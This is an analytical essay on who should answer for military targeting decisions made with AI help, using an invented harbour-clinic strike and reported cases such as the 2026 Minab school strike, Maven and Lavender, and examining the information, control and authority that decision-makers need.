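# Accountability for Military Decisions Made with AI: Who Answers, and the Information, Control and Authority They Need

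## What accountability means when AI helps make a military decision

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to help choose what to attack. Software sorts images, intercepted signals and field reports, then proposes and ranks targets. Some weapons select a target themselves after a person switches them on. Accountability for such decisions means that a person or body must explain them to someone entitled to judge them, and may face consequences.

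The best-known American system is Maven Smart System. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an Army corps using it in 2022 needed 20 people for the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. By early 2026 every US combatant command, the type of headquarters that runs American operations, held licences for it. Media reports describe it as a key part of the fast targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 American campaign against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led US forces in the region, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His statement establishes who gives the order, but not who should answer for it when it relies on software and on the work of people the commander may never meet. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 raises the same question.

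### One strike and five people

An invented case helps distinguish the parts. An army is fighting near a port town. A database analyst keeps records on several thousand buildings, and one record lists a two-storey building on the harbour road as an enemy communications post. The analyst last confirmed that entry three years ago. A software developer at a contractor built the AI system that combines the database with new sensor data each night and scores every site for military value. The developer left the age of each record off the screen to keep it uncluttered.

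A harbour building is fourth on a list of sixty sites. An intelligence officer forwards ten of them, including the building. A legal adviser reads the ten files and raises no objection. The commander approves the strike, and an hour later a missile destroys the building. It has housed a clinic for two years, and eleven patients and staff die in the strike.

Nobody in the chain meant to hit a clinic. Yet any of the five, by acting differently, might have prevented it.

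### Where AI enters the chain

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) divides targeting into four phases: commanders set goals, staff identify and list targets, forces carry out the attack, and staff assess the result. A decision-support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions to a person who formally decides. It can be used in any phase, although its use in setting goals is probably still mostly aspirational. It can find a target, for instance by flagging someone whose daily movements resemble those of suspected fighters. It can also rank targets, as in the harbour case, or recommend a munition. During an attack, it can track the target. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place.

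An autonomous weapon is used only in the attack itself. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines it as a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. It strikes when sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. A landmine fits the definition, and air-defence systems that fit it generally run on simple rules, according to the ICRC.

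The difference changes what the human decides. In the harbour case, the commander approves an attack on one building at one time. If the commander had instead launched an armed drone to circle the town and strike whatever matched the profile of a communications post, nobody would have chosen the harbour building. Under the duty the ICRC describes, the commander would have had to judge in advance whether every strike the drone might make, anywhere and at any time during its operation, would be lawful.

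In practice, the line between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons is not always clear. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator engages the target, and an automatic mode, in which the system does. Blanchard and Bruun also warn that a decision-support system can effectively become an autonomous weapon if its operators passively approve whatever it recommends. Accountability therefore depends more on what the people around a system knew and could do than on how the system is labelled.

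### What the law requires of the decision

The ICRC sets out three basic rules for attacks under the law of war, or international humanitarian law. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it would break either of the other rules. In the ICRC's view, humans must make these judgments and remain accountable for them.

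Under the rules, civilians can die without anyone being guilty. The law professor Chris Jenks, in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), imagines one commander with two aircraft, one crewed and one AI-enabled. Each mistakes a school for an enemy command post and attacks it. The example raises the question of whether the same mistake could be reasonable in a human and unreasonable in an AI system. Investigations of ordinary combat incidents often fail to pinpoint anyone responsible, and Jenks asks why people who tolerate that should expect more once AI plays a part. His challenge is fair, because a rule that someone must be guilty whenever AI was involved would be stricter than the rule for other incidents. But requiring an explanation does not presume guilt, and the requirement can apply to both aircraft.

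### Responsibility and accountability

"Responsible" has several senses, and arguments about AI in war often slide from one to another. The philosopher Kate Devitt (2023), writing on military teams of humans and AI, takes up a list from the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI. Causal responsibility concerns what brought an event about. Moral responsibility concerns who must answer for it and may deserve blame. Legal responsibility is a matter of liability, and role responsibility a matter of whose duty it was to act. (The Declaration adds a fifth, "virtue" responsibility, which is trustworthiness.)

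Causal responsibility requires only contributing to an outcome. The stale record and the screen layout both helped cause the clinic's destruction. Moral responsibility requires more. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (Duff, 2009) gives the example of a guest who knocks over and breaks a valuable vase. If a child running down the hall knocked the guest into it, or if the vase was behind a door the guest had every reason to open, the guest caused the breakage but is not to blame.

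Legal guilt and moral blame do not always coincide. In English law, a guest who damages a host's property through carelessness alone deserves some blame but does not commit criminal damage, which requires intention or recklessness. Yet a person can be guilty of polluting a river without being at fault. The analyst who forgot to recheck the harbour building may, like the guest, be at fault but guilty of no crime. The analyst still had a duty to keep the record current, and would have had it even if the missile had never been fired.

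Accountability is a relationship between people. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever judges the actor. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability requires all of these elements. A defence ministry that releases video of the harbour strike is being transparent, but this does not hold the commander to account if nobody can question the commander about it. Bovens argues that consequences must be possible, even if they are never imposed, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. They can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and a body other than the forum may impose them.

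Several forums may want an answer about the clinic: a superior officer, a military court, a parliamentary committee or an inspector general. Each asks for different information and applies its own standard, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Because their standards differ, a commander might satisfy the court and still be removed from command.

Having to answer is also different from being to blame. In Duff's example, a driver who hits a parked car immediately owes the owner an explanation, which may be a good one, such as that the steering failed despite proper maintenance. The driver is to blame only if the explanation is inadequate. Similarly, the commander can owe a full account of the clinic strike without being to blame for it.

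### One person, several people or an organisation

Outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what to an organisation's conduct. This is the problem of many hands, and Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it.

A forum can hold the person at the top accountable for everything and leave that person to deal with subordinates internally. This suits the way armies are organised, and it tells the families of the dead who is answerable. But it may also mean blaming a commander for a database entry the commander never saw. Alternatively, the forum can judge each individual by their actual contribution, with the analyst answering for the database record, the developer for the screen design, and the officer for what went forward. Bovens considers this morally far more adequate, but someone has to work out who contributed what, and AI adds to that work. Blanchard and Bruun note that it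 may be hard to trace how a system reached a given recommendation, and that the choices behind it may date from early in the system's design.

A third way holds any member of an organisation answerable for what the whole organisation does. Bovens thinks it suits small bodies such as cabinets and little else, since it makes a statistician who only processed the figures as answerable as the director who ordered the fraud. The fourth way holds the organisation itself, such as the army or the state, answerable, so no forum needs to work out which official did what. Its limits are partly legal, because when Bovens wrote, most European countries gave public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution, which left civil and administrative claims.

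These arrangements can operate at the same time. The army might compensate the families while a court examines the commander and the contractor disciplines the developer. Shared accountability is more specific and means that two or more parties each answer for the same decision. If the commander and the legal adviser shared it, both would have to justify the strike itself, and the adviser could not reply that their job was only to read the files.

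### Why information, control and authority

Whoever answers for a decision needs to have had the information, control and authority to make it well. Information is what the person knew, or could reasonably have found out, about the target, the system and the likely effects. Control is the practical ability to change or stop what happens. Authority is the recognised right to decide, refuse, delay or stop.

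The first two have a long history. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Nicola Lacey (2015) finds at the core of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's work the idea that people are answerable for their actions because they can understand what bears on those actions and control their own behaviour. She traces this idea back at least to Aristotle. Devitt applies it to military teams and adds that a blameworthy person must have had autonomy over the decision, which someone acting under coercion lacks.

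In an army, much of that autonomy comes with rank and role, so authority should be treated separately from control. The developer may be able to delete the harbour building from the list remotely without having the authority to do so. The commander has the authority to call off the strike, but may be unable to once the missile is in flight.

One argument for the three conditions is fairness, which Duff defends in two ways for criminal law. Punishment is a burden, and people should have a fair opportunity to avoid it. Conviction also condemns a person, and only people at fault deserve that. Neither version excuses someone who chose not to know. The vase example depends on what the guest could have been expected to know, and Devitt likewise does not excuse people whose own actions kept them uninformed. A commander who never asks how old the records are cannot use ignorance of their age as an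 excuse. But it would be unfair to blame the adviser for the deaths if the adviser had spotted the problem and objected but had no right to stop the strike.

The other argument concerns future conduct. Bovens observes that officials who expect judgment adjust their conduct beforehand, and Devitt quotes the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 called accountability a powerful tool for motivating better practices. This works only if officials are able to act differently. An intelligence officer who expects questions about old records will check their dates, provided the dates are available, there is time to look, and the officer has the authority to hold a file back. Without those conditions, punishing the officer does not improve how the next one works, and may only discourage people from taking the job.

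Duff reports, without endorsing, the serious counterargument that it may be better to punish bad outcomes without requiring proof of fault. Fault is hard to prove, and if prosecutors must prove it every time, many careless people will escape punishment and the law will deter less. Applied to war, the argument is that commanders would demand better databases if they knew they would be punished for every wrongly struck clinic. Perhaps they would, but only because they have some power over the databases, just as the threat of punishment works on a shopkeeper who sells unsafe food because the shopkeeper could have checked the stock. The three conditions therefore still apply, but at an earlier moment, when the databases could be improved. As a compromise, British food law makes the seller of unsafe food answer for the sale but lets them escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable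 precautions. A commander could be asked for the same proof.

### When several people answer together

The three conditions might be enough if one person had kept the record, read the list, checked the law and given the order. When five people divide that work, the conditions can all be met for each part and the clinic still burns. The intelligence officer assumes the analyst checks old entries before they reach the system. The legal adviser assumes the officer has compared the file with a recent image. The commander takes the adviser's silence to mean somebody has verified the target. Each has the means to check but reasonably thinks it is someone else's job.

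People who answer jointly therefore need a fourth thing, shared understanding. This means that they hold the same beliefs about the situation, the goal and each other's roles, and can rely on one another to hold them. Software can help with part of this. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions that define a military decision-support system, one of which is sharing a body of knowledge so that users have a common understanding. In the harbour case, though, the officer, the adviser and the commander could all have seen the same score on the same screen and still held three different beliefs about who had confirmed what the building was.

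## Information: what the person deciding must know

The harbour commander destroyed a clinic, believing it was a communications post. Whether that belief excuses the commander depends on what philosophers call the knowledge condition, which holds that people deserve blame for an outcome only if they knew what they were doing or should have known. Commanders who strike a clinic or a school rarely know what it is, so the main difficulty is deciding whether they should have known.

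### What a commander needs to know

A commander needs the date of the evidence about a building as much as its content, because the building's past use does not settle whether it is a military objective today. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis in Just Security, points out that the treaty definition of a military objective refers to "the circumstances ruling at the time". In cases of doubt, attackers must presume that a school is civilian. Errors about targets are common. According to law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, researchers who studied more than 2,000 incidents traced half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification.

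Commanders who rely on software also need to know which sources feed it, how old the data from those sources is, how often the software is wrong about sites like the one in question, and what it cannot detect. They do not need to know its code. During the Iran war, the Maven Smart System merged radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and electronic communications into a "common operating picture", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Commanders cannot tell from such a picture how old each layer is unless its designers display the dates.

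The likely harm depends on who will be in or near the building at the planned hour and on what the munition will do. A mistake about the target also distorts the estimate of harm. Just Security notes that an officer who mistook the Minab school for an unoccupied military building might have expected little civilian harm, and the strike would then have passed the proportionality test on paper.

### When ignorance is itself a fault

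The philosopher Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), describes a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. A recent issue of a medical journal had warned of the danger, but the doctor had not read it. When treating the baby, the doctor means well and does not know the risk. Any fault lies in the earlier failure to read the journal, which Smith calls the "benighting act".

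Investigators can look at a strike in the same way. The harbour commander may have done their honest best with the file on the day, but their ignorance is still a fault if they had an earlier reason to check, they had the means to do it, and the check would have revealed the clinic. If the enemy had left the building overnight and doctors had moved in that morning, a commander who skipped last week's check would have been careless, but the carelessness would not have caused the deaths.

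A commander with sixty sites has to rely on other people to check most of them. That is reasonable as long as those people have the duty and the means to check, and nothing suggests that they have failed to. In 1999 the CIA, using outdated maps, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times (2026), and the strike killed three Chinese citizens. Their assumption may have been understandable, but it is harder to defend in officers who have that case to learn from.

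The law makes some allowance for honest mistakes. Just Security explains that, under the American approach, a reasonable, good-faith belief that a target is lawful satisfies the duty to attack only military objectives. A sincere but negligent belief does not make the strike lawful, although it may reduce the person's guilt. The law on commanders has its own "should have known" standard. How much checking is reasonable depends on the time and resources available. Staff who spend weeks planning an attack on a fixed building can check far more than an air-defence crew with two minutes to decide. Human Rights Watch (2026) applied the same reasoning to Minab, concluding that the US military had to take all feasible precautions even if nobody meant to hit a school, and that it clearly did not.

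Gideon Rosen, in *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), doubts that anyone can often be confident about blame of this kind. If ignorance is culpable only because of an earlier failure, that failure must be culpable too. If Smith's doctor thought the journal could wait, the doctor was also ignorant of how much the reading mattered, and is to blame for that only if it came from a still earlier culpable failure. Rosen argues that this chain can end only at a moment when the person knowingly did wrong, and outsiders can seldom be sure that there was such a moment.

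Rosen's argument is hard to answer when nobody has specified what a person must find out. Armed forces can partly avoid it by assigning that duty in advance. An officer with written orders to confirm the date of every record, and training that explains why, can hardly claim not to have known that dates matter. The officer may still forget, and philosophers disagree about whether simple forgetting deserves blame.

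### Why a confidence score is not enough

Suppose the commander does ask how reliable the software is. A district contains 1,000 sites, of which 20 are military. The system flags 95% of the military sites and 5% of the civilian ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military sites | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Civilian sites | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All sites | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

Of the 68 flagged sites, only 19 are military, so a flag is right 28% of the time. A commander who struck every flagged site would hit 49 civilian buildings to destroy 19 military ones. The system rarely flags a civilian site by mistake, but civilian sites outnumber military ones 49 to 1, so its false flags outnumber its correct ones.

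Many systems attach a confidence score to each flag, such as 0.95. Sometimes the score measures only how closely a site resembles the examples the system learned from, not how often such flags are right. Engineers can calibrate the scores so that 95% of the test sites scored 0.95 are military, but that figure holds only for the mix of sites in the test. If the engineers tested the system on 500 military and 500 civilian sites, and it flagged 475 of the military sites and 25 of the civilian ones, 95% of its flags would be right. With the same error rates, only 28% of its flags would be right in the district, where a much smaller share of the sites is military.

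By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a flagged site is military are the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of the rates at which the system flags military and civilian sites. That ratio is 95 to 5, or 19. In the test, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. In the district, they rise from 1 to 49 to 19 to 49, a probability of 28%. For a flag in the district to be right 95% of the time, the system could wrongly flag only one of the 980 civilian sites, an error rate of about 0.1% instead of 5%.

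The commander therefore needs to know what share of the sites under search are military, which the system cannot work out from an image of one building. Often nobody knows the share, and it changes during a war. Tom O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July 2026 Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Once forces have struck the obvious bases, real targets are rarer among the remaining sites, so a flag with the same score is more likely to be wrong.

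A second check helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose analysts compare the 68 flagged sites with new images, keep all 19 military ones and correctly reject 44 of the 49 civilian ones. Of the 24 sites left, 79% are military. But if the analysts only look up each site in the database that supplied the system's data, they will confirm the database's mistakes. The error rates may be wrong for the same reason. If the testers assume the database is correct, and it lists a school as a naval base, they will count a flag on the school as a success.

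### The school in Minab

An old database entry was central to the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The strike took place on Saturday 28 February 2026, a school day and the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. Teachers had heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and were calling parents to fetch their children, according to the Associated Press (*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, 2026). A UN fact-finding mission concluded that an American airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026), though Just Security says there were three. A preliminary American military investigation also found the United States responsible, although President Trump has said he does not think it was.

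Counts of the dead differ. Reuters (2026) reported that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said the strike killed 150 students. In March, Iranian officials put the total at 175 or more. State media later gave 168, which some reports treat as the total and others as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 adults. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and estimates the toll at between 157 and 168. The UN mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.

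The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. Satellite images reviewed by The New York Times show that it was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, and the walls were painted blue and pink. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had its own website.

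At least one American analyst noticed the changes and used a digital intelligence tool to flag them in 2019, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets. Other staff reviewed the building several times, and nobody updated its entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years late. It is unclear whether the analyst had a better way to raise the alarm. In a July 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target.

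According to The Washington Post, every target in the database has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. For the school, an insider could say only that this was "probably" either the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war, which suggests how unclear the duty was from outside. The New York Times reported that the DIA had long given Iran's navy less attention than Iran's missiles, China or North Korea.

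The imagery was reportedly seven years old, but its age doesn't fully explain the mistake. Pictures from about 2019 would have shown the fence and the separate entrances, and probably the play area too. Reviewers may have seen the school in the picture and taken it for part of the base. Reed Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, observes that people with outdated information and no earlier images for comparison had little reason to doubt that the area was military. Even a new photograph might not have corrected that assumption, but an internet search probably would have.

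The mistake could have been caught at several later points. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers should update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. American doctrine also provides for "target vetting", a check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Vetting is optional, although a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command did review its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone began the vetting process. Albergotti describes a further review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when a reviewer who notices something odd can ask for software to compare satellite images in detail. Nobody has established whether anyone at Central Command asked for this for Minab.

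A list of places that forces must not strike might also have stopped the attack. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the Pentagon's no-strike lists were well known to be out of date. The centre was updating them until Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff.

In July 2026 CNN reported, citing sources, that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes that decision to senior commanders who were rushing to provide targets for the start of the war. On this account, unlike the harbour commander, they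 had been warned that the data was old.

### Who knew what

The 2019 analyst knew that the building was a school, but a US official told the Associated Press that the target developers did not. The Central Command officers who set the coordinates had DIA data labelling it a military target. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders knew that some of their intelligence was badly out of date, but no report shows they knew this about the intelligence on the school. Nobody has publicly identified the person who approved the strike.

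The target developers have a partial excuse, because the analyst's note was in a tool that did not feed their database, but they could easily have found the school in public sources. The senior commanders have a weaker excuse. They had a reason to check, and they had the means, since the school was a fixed building that anyone could look up. Their best defence would be that analysts did not have time to update every record before the attack. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and commanders could have held back the sites with the oldest records until someone had rechecked them.

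Rosen might still hesitate to blame commanders who knew the data was old, because they may have sincerely believed that a fast opening attack justified the risk. Even so, they would have been judging how much danger to civilians to accept, and they can be required to explain that judgment.

### Human error or too much trust in AI

The first accounts, in March 2026, mostly attributed the error to people and old data. Officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were at fault, and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists, and he argued that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. A former senior defence official warned The Washington Post against assuming that Maven was involved, because the site had probably been on a target list already.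 But the Post also reported that Maven had suggested targets for the campaign, given their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

In September 2026 Bloomberg published an account sourced to people involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then recommended it as one of the sites to attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

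The two accounts are largely compatible. The March reports trace the false label to an old human record, and Bloomberg's report describes how the label survived. Just Security had earlier raised the possibility that software took in old target codes without verifying them, which would not have created the error but might have given it "a false aura of analytical confidence". People can easily take a site's place on a ranked list as proof that somebody has confirmed the site.

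Bloomberg's sources were closer to the review than most of the officials who spoke in March, early in the investigation, which is a reason to take overreliance seriously. But they too were anonymous, and people inside a military command may find it easier to criticise a tool than their colleagues. It is also unclear from the reports whether staff would have checked the school if Maven had not recommended it. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. At that pace, an old entry might have gone unchecked even without AI. On 26 November 2026 O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. He listed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI as the reported causes.

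More automation might have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare every target with public services such as Google Maps and pass anything odd to a person. This seems right for a school with a website, but someone would have to ask for the feature. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely request features that prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. He added that AI that only copies existing tasks can speed up the familiar error of leaving a false assumption unchallenged.

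### Opaque systems and useful explanations

A system is opaque to its users when they cannot tell why it produced a given result. This can happen because a contractor keeps the design secret or a screen leaves out the sources. The cause can also be technical. A neural network calculates a score from millions or billions of numerical settings that no engineer chose one by one, so even its developers may be unable to explain in plain terms why one roof scored higher than another. Critics often conclude from this that commanders cannot properly answer for decisions that rely on such systems.

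How serious the problem is depends on what the commander needs to find out. An explanation is useful if it helps someone tell a wrong recommendation from a right one in the time available. For the Minab school, the most useful explanation would have been as simple as "naval facility, according to a database entry that nobody has confirmed since before 2016". The record's origin and date would have been enough to prompt a second look, without any insight into an algorithm.

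Engineers can also highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a score. An analyst who saw that the software had relied on a watchtower could check whether the watchtower was still there. But highlighting would not have helped if the label came straight from a database. Another method shows what would change the result, for instance that the score would fall sharply if the building had its own street entrance, so the analyst knows to look for one. A language model can write a fluent justification that is quick to read, but the text may not reflect how the system reached its recommendation.

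Explanations can also do harm. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Knowing how often similar recommendations have been wrong may help a commander more, provided the figure comes from sites like those on the current list.

Defenders of AI reply that human judgment is opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) supports this. Shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often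 as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position as a reason. An intelligence analyst who says that a building "looks military" may be no better at reporting what prompted the thought.

The reply defeats the argument for banning a system merely because nobody can follow its calculations. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that they work. But commanders can learn things from a human analyst without access to the analyst's brain. They can ask when the analyst last looked at the building and what would change the analyst's mind, and the analyst can admit to never having checked. Also, two analysts may misjudge different buildings, whereas one faulty rule in a widely used system can produce the same mistake across hundreds of sites.

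A good track record can make up for much of what people don't know about how a system works, as it does with drugs, but only if someone collects the results. In war, this means checking after strikes what the buildings really were. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the AI's answer afterwards, because a military that does not assess the effects of its AI tools cannot tell whether they are making things better or worse.

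## Control: whether the person could have changed the outcome

Information about a target can prevent harm only if someone is able to act on it. If the legal adviser had recognised the harbour clinic ten minutes before launch, the patients' lives would have depended on whether anyone could still stop the strike.

### What control requires

People control an outcome when they have an alternative and enough time to choose it, and when their choice takes effect. The harbour commander could have removed the building from the list, used a smaller munition, or waited for a drone to photograph the street. The hour between approval and impact left time to cancel the strike, though perhaps not to fly the drone. Cancelling would have worked only if the order reached the missile crew before launch, or if the missile could be aborted in flight.

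Dean Korsak, a retired Air Force officer, gives the landmine as an example of a weapon that is difficult to control or recall once in place, in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. A soldier who laid one may see a bus approaching, know what will happen and be unable to prevent it. The soldier had control earlier, when deciding whether to lay a mine on that road, and can be asked to justify that decision.

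Philosophers disagree about whether people can be blamed only if they could have acted otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), Harry Frankfurt imagined a man who decides to do something, unaware that someone else would have forced him to do it if he had hesitated. He could not have avoided it, but he seems fully responsible, because the other person never had to step in. Similarly, a commander who willingly orders an illegal attack is not excused by the fact that a deputy would otherwise have ordered it. The lack of an alternative excuses people only if it explains why they acted. An operator whose abort button was broken therefore has an excuse if he wanted to stop the strike and found that he couldn't, but not if he never thought of pressing the button.

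Armed forces can have a person approve each attack, supervise the system with the power to veto, or set limits on it beforehand. The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) explains the military terms for these arrangements. A human is "in the loop" when they take a direct part in the system's decisions, and "on the loop" when the system can attack without their input but they can override it. Nobody can guide or override an "off-the-loop" system after launch, so only the limits set beforehand constrain it.

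### Approving each attack

If every attack needs an operator's approval, the weapon isn't launched when the operator is distracted or the radio fails. American officials usually describe their own practice as requiring human approval. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Defense Secretary Hegseth told a Senate committee, according to CNN. The White House has made a version of this a rule for nuclear weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the policy, which bars agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

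But a person who approves only the last step may have little left to decide. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time a person is asked for approval, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets in ways that constrain the choice. The harbour commander could reject any of the ten files, but could not choose a better target that the system had ranked too low for anyone to forward.

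People who approve strikes can also have too little time to change the outcome. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

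The Israeli army denied this account, telling The Guardian that it did not use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. The army and the officers contradict each other about what the software did, but they could both be right about the checks, since the army described what its rules required and the officers described what they had done. The officers were anonymous, but they were describing their own conduct in unflattering terms.

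If the officers' account is accurate, the review gave them control over one type of mistake. They could stop a strike when the system had marked a woman, because they assumed that the armed groups had no women. Twenty seconds was too short to discover that a male civilian was using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. Responsible Statecraft describes the people in such a process as laundering algorithmic decisions. That fairly describes what the approvals achieved, but the officers had less control over the outcome than whoever decided that 20 seconds was enough.

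### How long a thousand reviews take

American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the war against Iran, which matched the pace they had planned for. General Kurilla, Admiral Cooper's predecessor at Central Command, told ABC 17 News that the command had built a system that could handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours, with capacity for more. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports 13,000 strikes over 38 days, an average of 342 a day. It also cites a book on Maven that puts Maven's later pace at 5,000 targets in a single day.

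Nobody has published how long reviewers spent on each target, but it is easy to calculate how many reviewers a given standard would require.

| Targets in a day | Time on each | Reviewer-hours | People on eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 500 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 90 seconds | 25 | 4 |
| 342 | 30 minutes | 171 | 22 |
| 5,000 | 30 minutes | 2,500 | 313 |

The 500 hours in the top row would occupy about 21 people working for 24 hours without a break. At 90 seconds per target, one person working the same 24 hours would almost finish.

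Sixty-three reviewers is about three times the 20 people who did one corps' targeting work with Maven, but far fewer than the 2,000 who did that work in 2003. Twenty people on eight-hour shifts have 160 hours between them, which is less than ten minutes for each of 1,000 targets, even if they do nothing else. A military that uses software both to cut its staff and to raise its number of targets is therefore choosing to review each target less.

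Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. A military could use AI to sort this material, which could give reviewers more information to check a target against and more time to check it. But the incentives favour speed. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* calls time the most compelling measure of how well AI performs in targeting, and by that measure a careful review looks like a delay. Marijan, in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, warns that judgment may become procedural rather than reflective.

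Extra reviewers do not give the commander more time. A commander who personally approves 500 targets in a 12-hour shift has about 86 seconds for each, and has to trust the people who prepared the files. But much of the review can be finished before the fighting starts. Four people working eight-hour days could give 1,000 fixed sites half an hour each in 16 working days. Reviewing targets in advance does not help with a missile launcher that will drive off in ten minutes.

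### Supervising with a veto

When a person only supervises the system, rather than approving each attack, an attack goes ahead unless they stop it. To stop it, they have to notice the problem, work out what is wrong and intervene before the weapon fires.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's equipment also queried the jet's identification system and received no valid reply, probably because that system had failed. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threats in Iraq. The crew's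 training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. They could have held fire, but they believed that a missile was coming at them and had little means of checking in that time.

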